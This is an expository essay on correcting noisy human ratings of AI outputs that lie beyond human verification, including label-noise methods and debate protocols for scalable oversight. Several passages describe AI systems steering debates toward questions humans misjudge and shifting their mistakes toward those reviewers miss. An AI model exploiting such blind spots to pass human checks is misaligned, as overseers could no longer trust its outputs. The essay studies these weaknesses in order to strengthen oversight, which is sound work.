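# Assumptions for correcting human labels on tasks too hard for humans to check

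## Background: correcting labels when the hardest cases cannot be checked

AI developers rely on human ratings to train models and to measure how good they are. A rater reads an output and labels it, for example as "correct" or "incorrect", and some of these labels are wrong. If reliable answers exist for some of the outputs, developers can compare them with the labels, measure how often raters err and in which direction, and adjust the totals. Epidemiologists have done this for decades with imperfect tests for disease. But when AI systems produce work so hard that nobody has reliable answers for any of it, nobody can measure the raters' error rates, and any adjustment rests on an assumption about how people err on such work that nobody has been able to check.

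### The running example: judging AI-written mathematics

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges, most of them strong former olympiad contestants, marked 5,062 AI-written proofs of competition problems as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges err independently, that implies an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate is probably higher, because most of the disagreements came from a flaw that one judge had overlooked, and a flaw subtle enough for one judge to miss has a fair chance of being missed by the other. When both miss it, they agree, so the agreement rate doesn't reveal the error.

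Research mathematics is harder to judge, but trusted answers still exist for some of it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gathered ten research problems whose contributors had solved them but not yet published the solutions. They ran four AI systems on the problems and brought in 30 expert referees to grade the 39 resulting solutions. The referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Harvard FAS reported that Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among its main findings. For the next batch, the organisers let wrong solutions score below zero, while a blank page scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this rule makes the burden of reading a bad proof part of the evaluation. The best system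 in that batch got nine of the ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

Other problems have not already been solved by any contributor. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts offering full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution. Their paper is a polemic, but it is hard to dispute their point that vetting depends on expert attention, which is limited.

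Computers can do part of the vetting for mathematical proofs. Lean, a programming language for proofs, comes with a checker that accepts only valid derivations. But as El Louadi (2026) argues in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians wanted to know. In ten Lean-checked results that OpenAI published in August 2026, El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proof that people didn't need to read and 55.6 KB of statements that they did, including 218 custom definitions. The checker leaves people far less to review, but what remains requires expertise. Most kinds of work that people ask of AI have no such checker.

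The example for what follows, then, is a group of raters who judge AI-written mathematical arguments, with trusted answers for the easier arguments only.

### Terms

A *weak label* is a cheap, fallible judgment of an output, here one rater's "correct" or "incorrect". The *trusted subset* is the set of outputs for which a reliable answer is also known. *Difficulty* is a number meant to measure how hard an output is to judge, which can differ a lot from how hard it was to produce. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that posed formulas for mathematical constants. Anyone can easily test these formulas numerically, although proving them may take unusual mathematics. The 4,802 pages of proofs that contestants sent in were not easy to judge.

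The *verification limit* is the difficulty above which no trusted answers are available. In practice the limit is gradual, since people can get a few more trusted answers with enough money and time, but treating it as sharp doesn't weaken the argument.

Raters can make two kinds of error. The *false-approval rate*, a, is the probability that a rater approves an output that is wrong. For example, OpenAI was confident in one of its attempts at the first round of First Proof, but experts who reviewed it found it incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The *false-rejection rate*, r, is the probability that a rater rejects an output that is right. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, the second person to grade a solution sometimes failed it because they did not know that a theorem it cited exists and applies.

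One of the two rates can fall while the other rises. When Sorani and colleagues had AI graders follow a more careful procedure, wrongly passed proofs fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, while verdicts harsher than the human experts' rose from 13.9% to 18.0%. These figures are shares of all verdicts, not a and r themselves, and the graders were machines, but a person told to be strict would presumably shift the same way. When a and r are equal, the error is *symmetric*, and e denotes both rates.

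Finally, q is the true probability that an output is correct or, for a batch of arguments, the share that are correct. The *approval rate* is the probability that a rater approves an output, or the share of the batch that the raters approve. We can observe the approval rate, but we want to know q.

### The basic equation

Approvals have two sources. Some outputs are right, and the rater lets them through with probability 1 − r. The others are wrong, and the rater lets them through with probability a. Adding the two gives

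approval rate = (1 − r)q + a(1 − q).

Collecting the terms in q turns the right-hand side into a + (1 − a − r)q, and solving for q gives the inverse:

q = (approval rate − a) / (1 − a − r).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it the same way and applies it to a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%. In machine learning, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the version in which a and r can vary between examples. The equation also underlies corrected training losses, which let a model learn from weak labels as if they were true ones.

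*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which corrects the verdicts of AI judges, uses a = 0.3 and r = 0.1 as its illustration, and the same values can illustrate a human rater. If 600 of 900 arguments are right, the rater approves 540 of the right ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, for a total of 630 and an approval rate of 70%. The inverse gives (0.7 − 0.3)/0.6, or 67%, which is the true share of right arguments.

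Here the raw approval rate was only slightly off. If the same rater judges a worse batch, with 180 right arguments out of 900, approvals come to 162 + 216 = 378, or 42%, more than double the true 20%. The inverse again recovers 20%. With these error rates, the raw approval rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the arguments are right, and too low when more than 75% are.

The two batches also show why the correction uses a and r rather than a more obvious measure, such as the share of approved arguments that are right. That share is 86% in the good batch (540 of 630) and 43% in the bad one (162 of 378), although the rater has not changed, because it depends on q, the quantity being estimated. Lee and colleagues show more generally that if the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers stay fixed, the correction still works when the share of right answers changes, unlike several rival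 methods.

We call the denominator, 1 − a − r, *informativeness*. When it is zero, the rater approves right and wrong outputs equally often, so the approval rate equals a regardless of q, and q cannot be recovered. Menon and colleagues rule this case out by requiring a + r to be less than 1. When informativeness is positive, the correction divides any error in the measured approval rate by the informativeness, so an error of three percentage points becomes five points when informativeness is 0.6 and thirty points when it is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability.

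Below the verification limit, we can find a and r by counting. The rate a is the share of incorrect trusted outputs that the rater approved, and r is the share of correct ones that the rater rejected.

### One number, three unknowns

Past the limit of what humans can check, there are no verified labels to count. Ratings may still be plentiful, but they give only an approval rate, which leaves one equation with three unknowns, q, a and r. More ratings would make the approval rate more precise but would not determine the unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, count the unknowns in the same way for a diagnostic test with no reference test to compare it against.

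Suppose raters approve 70% of the arguments on open problems. At least two stories fit.

| | q | r | a | Right and approved | Wrong and approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good output, fair rater | 80% | 15% | 10% | 68% | 2% | 70% |
| Bad output, misled rater | 20% | 10% | 65% | 18% | 52% | 70% |

The misled rater accepts 90% of right arguments, slightly more than the fair rater does, and still does better than chance. But misled raters tend to accept wrong arguments that look right, and a proof that is flawless on the routine steps and vague on the hard one seems well suited to mislead them.

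Assuming that raters beat chance does not narrow down q either. The approval rate is a weighted average of 1 − r and a, with weights q and 1 − q. For any q from 0 to 1, we can set 1 − r a little above 70% and a a little below it so that the average is exactly 70%. So q is not *identified*, meaning that the data and the assumptions do not fix it uniquely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) show the same for any number of label categories in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*. We can always attribute part of the labeller's supposed error to the "true" labels instead and still reproduce the same observed labels.

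Hiring more raters replaces an assumption about difficulty with an assumption about independence, and it is not obvious that this is an improvement. Lewis and Torgerson explain how the approach works in medicine. If every patient gets three tests whose errors are independent, the pattern of results supplies seven free counts, which are generally enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the prevalence, plus two error rates per test). But Lewis and Torgerson think independence is tenable only when the tests rest on different biology. Three mathematicians reading the same proof are not much like such tests. If a step is justified "by standard arguments" and those arguments fail, all three may accept it for the same reason.

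### What could link the easy range to the hard one

So the trusted answers below the limit are evidence about the outputs above it only under an assumption that connects the two ranges. People who use the correction routinely make such an assumption, often without stating it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states its assumption openly. That study measured how well an AI model recognises when two reviewers' remarks are similar, using 164 pairs built around AI-written reviews. It then applied the measured error rates to pairs of human reviews, though none of the 164 was such a pair. The paper calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". Lewis and Torgerson would urge caution, since they think a test's accuracy depends on the population as much as on the test.

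One could assume that the link between checkable and uncheckable cases is purely local. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that labellers have similar error rates on similar examples, and use this to estimate error rates that vary from image to image. This helps with outputs just past the verification limit, because they resemble examples with trusted labels. It helps less with outputs further past the limit, which include the interesting ones.

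Three bolder candidates remain, and each reaches as far as one likes:

- The *constant-error assumption* is that a and r are the same at every difficulty, so rates measured on competition proofs apply unchanged to open problems.
- The *growing-error assumption* is that neither rate ever falls as difficulty rises, in the spirit of Menon and colleagues' remark that one expects noisier labels on intrinsically harder examples.
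- The *invariant-mechanism assumption* lets a and r move either way but holds fixed the rule by which a rater turns an output's truth and its *cues* (visible features, such as confident wording) into a verdict. Lee and colleagues mention a version of it for AI judges, with length and style as the cues.

An acceptable assumption has to let us draw a useful conclusion, though not always q itself, since some purposes need less. It also has to be plausible for real people reading proofs. Stronger assumptions are less plausible because people can violate them in more ways. Someone should also be able to notice when the assumption fails.

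That last demand is harder to meet than it looks. If we keep a = 0.3 and r = 0.1 past the limit and raters approve only 20% of the arguments there, the correction gives q = −17%, which is impossible, so the error rates must have changed. Edwards and colleagues and Lewis and Torgerson both treat impossible estimates as a sign of wrong error rates. This check is useful, but with these rates it misses any change that leaves the approval rate between 30% and 90%. The misled rater in the table approves 70% of the arguments, which the correction turns into a plausible 67%, when the true figure is 20%.

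## How much must be known about the rater's error

Past the verification limit, the approval rate alone doesn't determine q, but not every use requires q. A lab needs q itself to report how often its system is right. To throw out bad arguments, it only needs to know whether each one is more likely right than wrong. To keep the best of sixteen attempts at a problem, it only needs to rank them. An assumption about raters can therefore be too weak for one of these purposes and strong enough for another.

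From here on, q, a and r can differ from one argument to the next. A model that learns from ratings uses an argument's features, and several arguments can share the same features while only some of them are right. An argument's q is the share of arguments with its features that are right, so q can be between 0 and 1 even though each argument is either right or wrong.

### The yes-or-no answer

Suppose error is symmetric, so that a = r = e. Subtracting one half from both sides of the basic equation gives

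approval rate − ½ = (1 − 2e)(q − ½).

If the raters' error rate e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so raters approve an argument more often than not exactly when it is more likely right than wrong. An argument that is 80% likely to be right gets 74% approval if e is 0.1 and 56% if e is 0.4, a majority in both cases. Menon and colleagues prove more generally that when error is symmetric and below one half for every output, the classifier that makes the fewest expected mistakes against the weak labels also makes the fewest against the true ones. The result doesn't require knowing e, which can vary between outputs in any pattern.

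This assumption is far weaker than constant error. Raters could get steadily worse as arguments get harder, and the majority would still be right as long as the raters' error rate stayed below one half. But researchers have measured human error above one half on some kinds of question, and on those the majority is wrong.

The result also holds for individual arguments but can fail for a batch that mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose a batch contains 50 easy arguments that are all wrong and 60 hard arguments that are all right. If raters reject all the easy arguments and approve 36 of the hard ones (e = 0.4), they approve 33% of the batch, although 55% of it is right.

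Symmetry also limits what q can be, because symmetric error pulls approval towards 50%. An argument with 70% approval must therefore have a q of at least 70%, and assuming that error grows with difficulty can raise that minimum.

High error still makes learning harder, even when it does no harm in principle. Menon and colleagues measure the effect as *regret*, which is how much more often a classifier errs than the best possible one. Regret against the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2e_max) times regret against the weak labels, where e_max is the highest error rate on any output. The factor is 2.5 at e_max = 0.3, 10 at 0.45 and 50 at 0.49.

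To see where the factor comes from, suppose that 1% of arguments are so hard that e = 0.45, and that a classifier gets all of them backwards. It agrees with raters on 45% of those arguments, whereas a classifier that got them all right would agree on 55%. Over the whole set, agreement with raters drops by only 0.1 percentage points, while true accuracy drops by 1 point. A developer who tracked agreement with raters would hardly notice that the model had failed on the hardest arguments.

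The bound is pessimistic if hard arguments are rare and the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly. With e = 0.1 on the other 99% of arguments, the average factor is only about 1.3. Menon and colleagues give a second bound that uses this average, but it tightens more slowly as the classifier improves.

More error also requires more ratings. A majority vote of 15 independent raters is right about 95% of the time when e = 0.3, but the same reliability takes roughly 270 raters when e = 0.45. Menon and colleagues found that accuracy also fell with more error when they trained an algorithm to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping some of the labels, mostly for the digits that were easiest to confuse. The algorithm classified 95.7% of test digits correctly with 30% of the labels flipped, and 80.9% with 44.6% flipped.

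The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier. A simpler model has to trade accuracy on some outputs for accuracy on others, and in an example from Menon and colleagues, each output is weighted by 1 − 2e, where e is the rater's error rate on that output. An easy argument with e = 0.05 then counts nine times as much as a hard one with e = 0.45. So a simple model trained on ratings mostly fits the easy arguments, even if the rater's error rate never reaches one half.

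One half is the only cut-off that can be used without knowing the rater's error rate, e. If a journal will look at an AI-written argument only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, the matching approval rate is 0.9 − 0.8e. That is 82% if e = 0.1 and 54% if e = 0.45, so the journal has to know e. The same is true for anyone who loses more by accepting a wrong argument than by turning away a right one, which probably includes most people in research mathematics.

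### When raters err mostly in one direction

Symmetry is a lot to ask of people who read proofs. The misled rater in the earlier example was far from symmetric.

Suppose raters approve 60% of wrong arguments (a = 0.6) and reject 5% of right ones (r = 0.05). Informativeness is then 0.35, so their verdicts carry some information about correctness. But approval ranges from 60% for an argument that is certainly wrong to 95% for one that is certainly right, so a majority vote passes everything.

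A higher cut-off fixes this. Setting q to one half in the basic equation gives a cut-off of (1 + a − r)/2, which here is 77.5%. This depends only on the difference between the two error rates, a − r, so the misled rater, with a = 0.65 and r = 0.10, has the same cut-off. Anyone who only wants yes-or-no answers therefore needs to know this difference, but not how noisy the raters are overall, as long as informativeness is positive.

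A plain majority vote can tolerate more lopsided error when the true answers are clear-cut. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, consider the case where an output's features settle whether it is right, so that q is always 0 or 1. In that case, the majority is correct exactly when a and r are each below one half. They show that if q can take any value, only symmetric error below one half is safe. For example, with a = 0.4 and r = 0.1, an output with a 40% chance of being right gets 60% approval.

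Although each proof is either right or wrong, proofs are a clear-cut case only for a model that can tell sound ones from unsound ones. To a model that picks up mostly surface features, the two look alike and q is somewhere in the middle, so even a mild asymmetry in the rater's errors can make the majority label wrong.

### Putting outputs in order

A correct ranking requires that arguments with higher q always get higher approval. Constant error rates guarantee this, even when one is much higher than the other, because the approval rate a + (1 − a − r)q rises with q. If raters have a = 0.6 and r = 0.05, a majority will approve every argument, but given enough ratings, their approval rates will still put the arguments in the right order. A lab could use these ratings to pick the best of sixteen attempts, but it wouldn't learn whether that attempt was good.

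When the error rate varies between arguments, approval can rank them in the wrong order, even if the error is symmetric and below one half. An easy argument with q = 70% and e = 0.05 gets 68% approval, while a hard one with q = 90% and e = 0.3 gets 66%. The majority is correct about both, but the worse argument ranks higher. A lab that trained a model on such rankings would reward it for making arguments that are easy to judge.

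In an example from Menon and colleagues, raters err more on better outputs, with the error rate e equal to half of q. Approval peaks at 56% when q is 75% and falls to 52% when q is 95%.

To rule such cases out, they propose a condition called *boundary-consistent noise*, which has three parts:

- Some score puts outputs in the same order as q, and the error rates depend on an output only through its score.
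- Both error rates are highest where q is near one half, and they fall towards either extreme.
- The difference r − a never rises as the score rises.

The last requirement is the least intuitive. Raters might never reject a right argument, but approve half of the wrong ones when q is below one half and none when it is above. An argument with q = 40% then gets 70% approval, and one with q = 60% gets only 60%. Because r − a rises from −0.5 to 0 as q increases, approval ranks the worse argument higher. This requirement holds automatically when error is symmetric or constant.

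Menon and colleagues prove that, under the full condition, approval ranks outputs by q. They also prove a regret bound for rankings. Its main factor is one divided by the lowest informativeness on any output, and a second factor depends on how common correct outputs and approvals are.

But the condition treats hard cases as ambiguous ones. That is reasonable for handwriting, where a smudged digit is both difficult to read and close to a toss-up. Proofs can be hard to judge for other reasons. A 200-page argument may be very likely right and still be much harder to judge than a two-page argument with an even chance of being right. The pair above violates the condition, since the argument with the higher q also had the higher error rate. The condition therefore seems a poor description of human raters when the goal is to rank arguments of mixed difficulty.

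Neither ranking nor yes-or-no judgment is simply the easier goal. If the error rates themselves are unknown, the guarantees are as follows:

| What is known about the error | q | Majority verdict | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, below one half, same for all outputs | Only a range | Correct | Correct |
| Symmetric, below one half, varies between outputs | Only a range | Correct | Can fail |
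| Lopsided but informative, same for all outputs | Unknown | Can fail | Correct |
| Lopsided but informative, varies between outputs | Unknown | Can fail | Can fail |

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure how well a majority vote reflects the truth about a single output. For yes-or-no labels, their *relative signal strength* is

(approval rate − ½) / (q − ½),

or zero if that is negative. It is positive when most raters are on the right side and zero when most are on the wrong side. With symmetric error it is simply 1 − 2e. For raters with a = 0.6 and r = 0.05, it is 0.9 on an argument that is certainly right and zero on one that is certainly wrong.

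The measure leads to a limit on what anyone can learn from ratings alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the signal is weak or absent on a share s of outputs, no learning method can guarantee an excess error rate below s/2, however many ratings it uses. In the worst case, it can do no better than guess on those outputs. They also show that a method that trains on the ratings as if they were true has an excess error of at most s plus a term that shrinks with more data. With enough ratings, the worst-case guarantee from ignoring the noise is therefore within about a factor of two of the best possible.

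This surprising result applies only to methods that use nothing but ratings. Someone who also knows that a = 0.6 and r = 0.05 can move the cut-off to 77.5% and recover everything the majority vote loses. The three candidate assumptions are attempts to supply such knowledge on tasks too hard for humans to check.

How much it matters depends on s, which can be much smaller than the raw error rate. CIFAR-10N is a collection of small photographs that people sorted into ten categories. In its noisiest version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the true and the noisy labels and estimated that the signal vanishes on at most 4% of the pictures. A simple classifier that ignored the noise got 95.71% of test pictures right.

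We can't safely expect the same for proofs, because a yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way. With ten categories, wrong labels can be spread over nine alternatives, so the right label can still be the most common. Such an estimate also requires the true labels, so no one could make it for tasks too hard for humans to check.

### Why the right error rates may not be enough

Someone who knew a and r exactly could recover q for a batch with simple arithmetic. Using a and r to train a model is harder. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave a standard correction method the true error rates and found that it still failed.

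The method, *forward correction*, uses the error rates to convert the model's estimate of q into a predicted approval rate, then scores that prediction against the rater's actual verdict. With unlimited data, the method recovers q. The experiments applied the same idea to image categories. The model's accuracy rose above that of a model trained without correction, but fell back to the uncorrected level over a long training run.

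Feng and colleagues trace the failure to memorisation. Each image had a single label, and a large network can fit every label individually. If a single rater approved an argument, the loss is smallest when the predicted approval rate, a + (1 − a − r)q, is as high as possible, which happens at q = 1. If the rater rejected the argument, the loss is smallest at q = 0. A network that fits every verdict perfectly therefore copies the verdicts, whatever the values of a and r. The correction helps only while the network is still averaging over similar examples.

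The remedy is to make memorising harder. In one version, Feng and colleagues froze a pretrained network, trained only a simple classifier on its features, and blended pairs of training examples. With 90% label noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, this raised accuracy from 42.9% to 82.5%. However, on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs, the same method lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 61.9%, although a variant that trained the whole network reached 72.2%. Accuracy also improved as they raised the number of labels per image from one to ten. For proofs, extra labels would help less if raters all overlook the same flaw.

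Zhu and colleagues also recommend a simple classifier on frozen features, but without the correction. Feng and colleagues found that correction improved accuracy mainly when noise was high, but steadily improved *calibration*, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The two findings are easier to reconcile if accuracy and calibration are treated as separate goals. A model trained on uncorrected labels often still gets yes-or-no answers right, but its probabilities are generally unreliable, so a lab that wants q for each argument needs both the error rates and a training method that doesn't memorise the noisy labels.

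### A cap on the share of wrong answers

All of these conditions restrict how raters err on each output. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) uses a much weaker condition, assuming only that people answer at most some small share ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. Everyone may be wrong on these questions every time, so asking more people wouldn't help. The condition therefore allows for systematic mistakes, which can come from evaluators' biases, as *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns.

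Irving applies the cap to debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. A debate about a long proof would be reduced to small questions a person can answer, such as whether one line follows from another. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it.

Irving adds a rule that lets Bob mark up to a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds no matter which set of that size the human answers wrongly.

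Suppose Alice's statement is false, and people would wrongly side with her on a few crucial questions. If the cap holds, Bob's allowance covers all the questions that people get wrong, so he can mark them and put in the correct answers. Alice then loses, as she would before a judge who made no mistakes. Only Bob has to find the human errors in advance, and he has good reason to look for them.

The drawback is that Bob can also replace correct answers. If a true statement depends on 200 steps and the 200 questions about them fall within his allowance, he needs to change only one answer to win. In rater terms, the rule can eliminate false approvals but doesn't limit false rejections. That may be an acceptable trade for safety, but one rejected step can make an ordinary proof fail, so Alice needs redundancy, such as several separate routes to the same conclusion.

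A commenter on Irving's post gave a pessimistic example. Suppose the question is whether a certain program ever halts, and the judge can answer such questions about any program. Only a tiny fraction of those questions bear on this program, so Bob can rewrite all of them. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the judge.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol that uses more computation to check fragile arguments. It breaks a problem into d levels of subproblems and measures the fragility of the breakdown by a number ρ. The number of debates needed to catch a wrong answer reliably grows roughly as ρ to the power d. With five levels, that is 243 for ρ = 3 and 100,000 for ρ = 10, multiplied by a further factor for the size of the problem. More computation doesn't correct a wrong human answer, though, so the protocol doesn't replace Irving's rule.

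The rule is also hard to apply. Bob's marked set is far too large to write down, so Irving suggests keeping a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question as it arises. Sampling questions at random would show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to predict which answers would matter, and Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard.

A deeper problem is that the error rate ε depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally get from those that trained debaters end up asking. Suppose people are wrong about 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary questions, or 1%. If debaters steer every dispute towards those 1,000, people will be wrong about every question they face. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety.

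Bob's allowance doesn't solve this problem. If he may rewrite the answers to 1% of ordinary questions, he can rewrite every answer in such a debate, and Alice can't win even when she is right. If he may instead rewrite the answers to 1% of the questions actually asked, he can correct only a small fraction of the human errors, and false statements are accepted.

Such steering is plausible. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation shifts an AI system's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The First Proof referees' complaint about glossed-over steps fits that pattern.

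*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) instead counts errors over the questions actually asked. It drops the second debater, so a single AI system has to convince a person that it correctly carried out a long computation in which some steps depend on human judgments. The method requires that the result would stay the same if any share ε of those judgments changed. The person then has to check on the order of 1/ε judgments, however many the computation contains.

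This settles which questions count, but someone still has to show that people answer nearly all of them correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. A majority vote reduces error on questions where each person is wrong less than half the time, but increases it where each person is wrong more than half the time.

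Developers also have to choose a value for the cap, ε. In the comments on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested that where more time and expertise produce better answers, developers could pay for them on a sample of questions and measure how often ordinary judges go wrong. That would work close to the verification limit and less well far beyond it. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debates stop making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". An ε chosen that way is the largest error share that developers can guard against while debates still make useful progress, and people's actual error share could be higher.

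## Assuming that error does not change with difficulty

The simplest way past the verification limit is to measure the raters' error rates on tasks with trusted answers and use the same rates everywhere else. This is valid under the constant-error assumption, which requires that neither a nor r changes with difficulty. Both can be high, and they can differ from each other.

Most work on noisy labels makes a stronger assumption, that error depends only on the true class. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020) call this class-conditional noise in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*. For proofs, it would mean that every wrong argument has the same chance of approval, whatever its topic, length or style. This assumption implies that error is constant across difficulty, but the reverse doesn't hold. Raters might approve wrong arguments more often when the wording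 is confident, and the average error rate could still be the same at every difficulty if confident wording is equally common throughout.

The weaker assumption is enough to estimate what share of a batch is right, because that estimate depends only on the average error rates. Training a model requires the stronger assumption, because the model's input includes the wording of each argument. If confident wording makes people more likely to approve wrong arguments, a correction that uses one pair of error rates leaves that effect in the labels, and the model can learn it.

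Even if error does not change with difficulty, it can vary with topic or rater. Suppose raters approve 10% of wrong algebra arguments and 30% of wrong geometry arguments, however hard they are. If the wrong arguments in the trusted subset are half algebra and half geometry, the measured rate a of approving wrong arguments is 20%. If 90% of the wrong arguments on open problems are geometry, the true rate there is 28%, because the mix of topics is different. Measuring a separately for each topic solves this as long as every topic has some trusted answers, but a field of mathematics that turns up only in open problems has none.

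### Correcting each label

The basic equation corrects the total for a batch. To train a model, developers have to correct individual labels, and the simplest way is to replace each verdict with a score. Counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, the score is

(verdict − a) / (1 − a − r).

For the rater with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, an approval scores 1.17 and a rejection scores −0.5. Neither score is a valid probability, but the averages are correct. A right argument has a 90% chance of approval, so its average score is 1. A wrong argument has a 30% chance, so its average score is 0.

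Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, did the same for the training loss, the penalty that a model learns to reduce. Let L_right be the loss on an argument if it is right, and L_wrong the loss if it is wrong. The corrected loss is

- for an approved argument, [(1 − a)L_right − r·L_wrong] / (1 − a − r);
- for a rejected argument, [(1 − r)L_wrong − a·L_right] / (1 − a − r).

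Suppose a model gives an argument an 80% chance of being right. With the usual logarithmic loss, L_right is 0.22 and L_wrong is 1.61. For the same rater, the corrected loss is −0.01 after an approval and 2.30 after a rejection. If the argument is in fact right, the rater approves it nine times in ten, so the corrected loss averages 0.22, exactly the loss the true label would have given. However, the correction makes the training signal noisier. In Natarajan and colleagues' performance guarantee, the allowance for limited data grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a − r).

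They also give a method that only weights the labels. It uses the cut-off from the previous section, which was 77.5% for raters with a = 0.6 and r = 0.05. Mistakes on rejected arguments get a weight of 0.775 and mistakes on approved arguments get 0.225, so one rejection counts as much as 3.4 approvals. This is sensible because a rejection from such lenient raters is much stronger evidence than an approval.

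Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to neural networks and any number of categories in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They put the error rates in a table with one row for each true class. Their *backward correction* multiplies the losses by the inverse of this table, which with two categories gives the corrected loss above. Their *forward correction*, which Feng and colleagues later tested with the true error rates, applies the table to the model's predictions instead. The backward version makes the average corrected loss equal to the true loss for every model. The forward version has a weaker guarantee, that the best model is the same as under the true loss, but it avoids inverting the table, a step that can be unstable, and it did better in their experiments.

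### Finding the error rates

All of these methods need a and r. If raters have labelled the trusted outputs, counting is enough. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, found a way that works even if they haven't. Their *gold loss correction* has three steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data to predict the weak label.
2. Run it on the trusted examples and average its predictions within each true class. For proofs, the average predicted chance of approval among wrong arguments would be the estimate of a.
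3. Train a new model, with the ordinary loss on trusted examples and the forward correction on all the others.

They tested the correction method with label corruption ranging from none to total. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average error was about 7%, compared with 43% for a network trained without correction and 29% for one trained on the trusted examples alone. The method worked even when most of the labels were wrong, because the trusted examples show how the labels tend to be wrong.

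These results are impressive, but Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the label errors themselves, using a fixed table of error rates, so the assumption was true by construction. They also drew the trusted and untrusted examples from the same distribution. That is impossible past the verification limit, where the trusted examples are by definition the easier ones.

Patrini and colleagues' estimator needs no trusted answers, which makes it attractive for open problems. It does need "perfect examples", meaning outputs whose features leave no doubt about the answer. Raters approve an argument that is certainly right at a rate of 1 − r, and one that is certainly wrong at a rate of a. So if a model of the raters predicts approval rates between 60% and 95%, the estimator puts a at 60% and r at 5%.

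This works only if perfect examples exist. Suppose that the features of arguments on open problems never settle whether an argument is right, so that q ranges only from 20% to 80%. With a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, approval ranges from 42% to 78%. The method would estimate that a = 0.42 and r = 0.22, and the correction would then give the best arguments a 100% chance of being right, although one in five of them is wrong. Li and colleagues relax the requirement when there are three or more categories, but with only two, their condition still requires perfect examples of both. Even where such examples exist, they are presumably among the easiest arguments to judge, so applying their error rates to harder arguments assumes that error does not change with difficulty.

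The most recent improvement is in precision. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out that the older estimators depend on predicted label rates at single examples, where one poor prediction can ruin the result. They instead look for a group of examples that gets a given label as often as possible, and count the labels in that group. For proofs, the estimate of r would be the share of rejections in the group approved most often.

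De Juan and colleagues prove a bound on how far off the estimate can be with a finite amount of data. With 10,000 arguments in the group, sampling error adds at most about 2.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If 3% of the arguments in even the purest group are wrong, the bound grows by another 10 points when a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, although the actual bias would be about 2 points. The bound still assumes that error depends only on the true class, so it covers sampling error but not changes in the raters' error rates. De Juan and colleagues cite evidence that methods built on this assumption can work well when it is false.

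### A computer-use agent trained on corrected rewards

Developers already use this kind of correction to train AI systems. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Another AI model judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had finished the task, and that verdict was used as the reward.

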